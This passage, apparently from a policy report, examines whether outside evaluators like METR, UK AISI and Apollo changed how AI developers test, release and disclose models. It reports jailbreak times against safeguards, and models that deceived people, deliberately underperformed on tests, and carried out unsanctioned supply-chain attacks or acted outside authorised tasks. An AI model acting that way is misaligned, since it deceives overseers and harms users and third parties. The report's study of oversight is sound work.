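In the third review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers suggesting it could. Anthropic followed up with all five and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

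The correction would not make the survey much better evidence. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so even if all of them chose it, they could have believed the chance was 40%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported such automation during months of public use.

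METR's reviews clearly changed what Anthropic wrote, but there is much less public evidence that they changed how Anthropic trains, tests or monitors its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either 2026 review. It did not, and METR wants to end that arrangement, but while it lasts, a review that rejects a report's conclusion might never be published. Outside review is also not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

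### Have safeguards become harder to defeat?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later model's. But UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The 40-fold difference is hard to interpret. It probably exaggerates the improvement, because the expert defeated the first model with an attack that was already public. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing that attack, while the seven hours include developing a new one. But the testers have also become more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, calls time a "pretty rough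 metric" and says attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The improvement also varies by type of request and by company. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

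UK AISI's data suggest that greater capability alone does not explain why models became safer. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into them.

That effort includes fixing what UK AISI finds, new training methods, additional monitoring and the companies' own testing. To isolate the effect of collaboration, researchers would need to compare similar developers that did and did not work with the institute. Even then, the developers that admit testers may be the ones that already care most about safeguards. As a simpler check, UK AISI could withhold a few working attacks from a developer and try them again after a round of repairs. If those attacks had also stopped working, the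 developer would have fixed more than the examples it was given.

### Who vouches for the repairs?

| Finding | Reported change | Time taken | Who reports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Both fixed | One business day | OpenAI |
| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changes to products, enforcement and classifiers | Within a collaboration of about three months | OpenAI, which also relays UK AISI's view |
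| Weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | Patches and one redesign | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | Several updates, final version unverified | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring | Some patched | Not stated | METR |
| Weak arguments in the Opus 4.6 risk report | Revised text | Six days after the draft review | METR |

In the four cases that involve government institutes, the developer is the main source of information about the repair. UK AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards became "substantially strengthened" is better evidence, because the institute spent months attacking them and could tell whether its work was getting harder. But that judgment appears in OpenAI's post. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* briefly welcomes the collaboration and refers readers to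 the companies for details. The institute also has reasons to present the work as a success, since it needs continued access and government funding. The UK government promoted the safeguard results by saying that "huge strides are being made".

The public record probably leaves out many failures. A developer has little reason to announce that it ignored a warning, and an institute that announced this could lose its access or help an attacker exploit the flaw. So we can't estimate from six successful cases what share of reported flaws developers fix. In ordinary software security, researchers often give a company a deadline, such as 90 days, and then publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored adapting such disclosure practices to AI safeguards. A universal jailbreak may be harder to fix by a deadline than an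 ordinary bug, but an institute could at least publish how many of its reports remained unresolved.

Developers might also have found some of these flaws without the institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report jailbreaks. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Even if a developer would eventually have found a flaw, finding it sooner gives attackers less time to use it. The institutes probably found at least some flaws earlier than the companies would have. The ChatGPT Agent case is the most convincing example because of CAISI's unusual mix of skills.

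### Why a repair is the easiest change to obtain

A developer can often repair a safeguard without touching the main model, by retraining a small classifier or correcting a setting, and customers may never notice. The developer also benefits from the repair, because a hijacked agent harms paying users and a widely shared jailbreak is embarrassing. It can do the work privately, and it loses no sales by acting before its competitors. When CAISI reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI therefore had almost no reason to leave them in place.

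The developer also decides what the testers should look for. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards against OpenAI's own definition of misuse, and tested GPT-5.5 with malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. This makes repairs more likely, since the testers report failures of rules the company already wants to enforce. Such testing is less likely to make a company defend against a danger it has chosen to neglect, which may be one reason the same model can resist attack for hours on biology but only minutes on other subjects.

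Developers are less likely to make repairs that have larger drawbacks. Stricter classifiers, for example, can block legitimate researchers, and extra monitoring uses computing power that could serve customers. With open-weight models, the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Outside testers can still warn the developer about problems to avoid in its next model.

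A fault in the model's own behaviour is also harder to fix than a gap in a filter. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI announced that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be correct. OpenAI could not quickly remove the tendency to carry out such attacks by changing a setting. It would probably have to retrain the model and test it again, or rely on monitoring to catch the attacks. It already monitors Astra's use of tools, at "significant compute cost".

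## Has shared science changed larger decisions about release, access and pace?

Companies have promised to postpone models and to let outsiders publish what they learn inside the company. They would give up far more by keeping these promises than by repairing a filter, so whether they keep them is a better test of outside influence than any repair.

### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to say in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. They made softer promises about outsiders, agreeing to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", work towards sharing information, and explain how, if at all, governments, academics and the public took part in assessing risks.

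The signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had done so by around then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit ended, Magic and Naver followed within a few months, and most of the other seven companies published close to the deadline. That timing suggests the commitments led several companies to write a framework sooner than they otherwise would have.

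The frameworks are weakest where keeping the promise would hurt a company's business. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability that would make them pause development, although their central promise in Seoul was to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable.

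Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at conduct as well as documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from developers. Three of the eight resemble the Seoul promises about outsiders: external testing, information sharing, and incentives for third parties to report flaws. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study gave credit only for what companies disclosed, so a company that privately shared information with a government would score lower than it deserved.

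The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on safety more broadly. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or slightly lower. The ranking is roughly the same as in the other studies, which is some evidence that the method is sound, though all of them reward companies for publishing.

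The commitments also have no procedure for complaints. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a short account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but no one was responsible for deciding whether they were right.

### What the chief executives pledged in September 2026

Outside evaluators had very little access when the Seoul commitments were new. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access to models since. The promises of autumn 2026 were a large change from that.

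In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he asked every leading developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and said Anthropic was committing to it whatever other companies did. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

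Anthropic first followed up on 18 September, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The individual agreements therefore had to settle much of this.

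The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the companies' pledge as one to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That is weaker than a promise of employee-like access, since an auditor can work from documents the company hands over.

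In December the government added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the publication of standards that the auditors might be expected to apply.

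### Anthropic lets METR in

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them, which it held over METR's reviews earlier in the year. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category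 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*), so it could redact more by interpreting the categories broadly.

The power to redact mattered a great deal in METR's next publication, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

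METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On an index combining many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

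The range is so wide that readers need the underlying evidence to judge whether "twice" is the right summary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

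Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that Anthropic had not made clear. Anthropic's public report in August put its researchers' speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the version METR could read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

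A parliamentary committee in London then asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the report, but the committee can read it without publishing it.

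Gyges doubts that METR could check Anthropic even if METR saw every page. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This objection seems stronger than the one about social ties, since METR has published several findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

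### OpenAI signs four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. They differ considerably from one another:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months. It will look for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control, and will publish two reports.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
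- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to find out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

OpenAI says the evaluators get the internal resources that each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data and saved versions of models, but evaluators still have less access than employees. An employee who saw something suspicious in one training run could look for it in another, whereas METR's first assessment covers only the largest run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks they plausibly satisfy the Accord, but he does not think they satisfy Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement does not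 mention. He hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to that pledge.

| | September pledge | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected material for each stage |
| Team | Embedded, ongoing | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Commitments, incidents, training and models | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about subversion |
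| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | No veto; redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Redaction of confidential material, but not for being unfavourable |

Apollo also has the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affect its work, and it has already done so. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models might act against users.

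Both companies gave outsiders access that no evaluator had a year earlier, though neither was legally required to. This was a substantial concession, and it is evidence that developers will do more than repair filters. But both companies kept final control over what the public may read, and OpenAI also limited what the evaluators may look for.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the September pledges and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

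When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

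The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

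OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator could break a rule about information while doing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work; METR was among the four organisations it chose in November.

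The effect on other employees may matter more than the merits of these three cases. An evaluator depends on staff to mention weaknesses that nobody wrote down. If engineers believe they could be fired for saying too much, they will say less, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

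### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

The closest documented case involves an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that it strategically deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in its safety documentation when it released the finished model in May 2025, and said that further training had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic never released the version that Apollo objected to, but its own researchers had also seen problems in early versions, and nothing in the public record suggests that Apollo's advice changed the release date.

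Other warnings had less visible effect. Apollo Research found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on tests and often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic released the model in September 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could confirm that its repaired safeguards worked.

Developers have delayed releasing models after their own tests, or to run more tests. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years so that it could do more safety testing, then released it on 5 August. OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful because it could not recall the model after release.

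GPT-6.1 Astra is a more important case because OpenAI withheld the model altogether, having planned to release it in October 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

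Those reports credit OpenAI's own tests, but outside science may have contributed. The news came on 28 September, the same day UK AISI announced that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is close to the fault reported in GPT-6.1, and OpenAI might have known the institute's results before they were public. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI for more than a year on tests for scheming and on how models behave when they think they are being watched. Findings from that work could well have gone into the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. But no public evidence supports either link, and OpenAI has enough resources that it could have found the same faults alone.

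OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by cancelling a flagship product. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for an improvement. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If it published which tests GPT-6.1 failed, who designed them and when it made the decision, outsiders could judge how much the collaboration had mattered. The case is good evidence that a developer will hold back a model over alignment, but so far it is very weak evidence that outsiders can make a developer do so.

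### Why did developers open up in 2026?

The order of events makes it less likely that the scientific panels were the immediate cause of the pledges of employee-like access. The Safety Report warned about autonomous agents in February, but no chief executive offered such access for the next seven months. The UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, after Amodei and Altman had made their pledges. Its July report, which criticised the fact that assurance of safety depended on developers' goodwill, came before them. But the passage in which Amodei makes his pledge cites bank supervision as the precedent and METR as a suitable evaluator, and does not mention any panel.

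Incidents explain the timing better. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and from late August further cases of agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two. According to Сизов, these cases increased the demand for independent checks. Public alarm grew in September, partly because the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*). Companies facing that much attention had good reason to promise measures the public could see.

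Evaluators probably influenced what the companies promised. "Embedded evaluators" would have been a much vaguer idea if no organisation had already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's work also helped turn the Hugging Face incident into evidence about how agents behave. Because of its late-August report, the public did not have to rely only on the account of the company whose agents had done the damage. Crediting the promises to either the incident or the science alone is therefore somewhat artificial.

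METR may also have affected the argument for slowing down. In May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's August report estimated the size of the speed-up. In September, Amodei named the speed-up as his first concern, and in his letter White gave the industry's accelerating pace as the reason for his appeal. This sequence is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic could easily have noticed the trend in its own productivity data.

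The prospect of regulation must have mattered too. The US government had started work on a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before the summer's incidents became public. President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June, and officials finished it in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Those tests are voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of large developers. A company that expects to be audited anyway gives up less by inviting auditors early, and may influence the rules.

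Commercial interest both encourages and limits independent scrutiny. Scrutiny can reassure business customers, and a developer that wants to slow down loses less if it can persuade its competitors to do the same. Gyges suspects that companies also use friendly evaluators to avoid a regulator with real power. Competition explains most of the limits on what evaluators can publish. Anthropic said it withheld METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which led Byrne to conclude that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

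On this evidence, the incidents and the public reaction made developers act in September, and the evaluators supplied a ready-made remedy. In 1988, a new scientific finding seems to have determined when DuPont reversed its position on CFCs. Nothing published by the AI panels has had an effect as easy to date.

### From a shared warning to a European rule

Panels might have more influence through legislation, which takes longer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is probably the best place to look for this influence, because it links an international warning to obligations on named companies.

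In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU was then finishing its AI Act. The introductory paragraphs of the final text repeat those words and attribute them to "international approaches", alongside concerns about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The Act also required the Commission's AI Office to take international approaches into account when organising a code of practice for developers.

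Independent experts led the drafting of the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group working on technical measures against severe risks while he was also leading the Safety Report. Haas's theory of expert communities would predict this overlap, but it makes the report's influence hard to separate from Bengio's, since he would have brought the same views to the code without the report.

The code singles out four severe risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a framework for managing these risks, report on each model to the AI Office, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply even to developers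 that don't sign. The Commission could begin fining developers under the Act in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In September 2025, less than two months after Google said it would sign the code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers. The timing is what one would expect if the code had prompted the change, but Google DeepMind presented it as the result of its own research on manipulation and did not credit the code. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework that April, before the code was final, so developers did not all agree that the subject belonged in these frameworks.

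| Link | Evidence | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warnings to the Bletchley Declaration | Researchers had warned of these risks and advised the hosts | Partly |
| Declaration to the AI Act | The Act repeats its wording | Yes |
| AI Act to the code | The Act provides for the code | Yes |
| Safety Report to the code | Bengio worked on both | Partly |
| Code to developers' obligations | Companies signed it | Yes |
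| Code to Google DeepMind's new risk category | Timing and subject match | No |
| Code to a delayed or altered release | None made public | No |

The best-documented links are between one official text and another. There is less evidence that scientific findings persuaded governments or that the resulting rules changed what companies did. Developers send their model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the code could have delayed a release without the public hearing about it.
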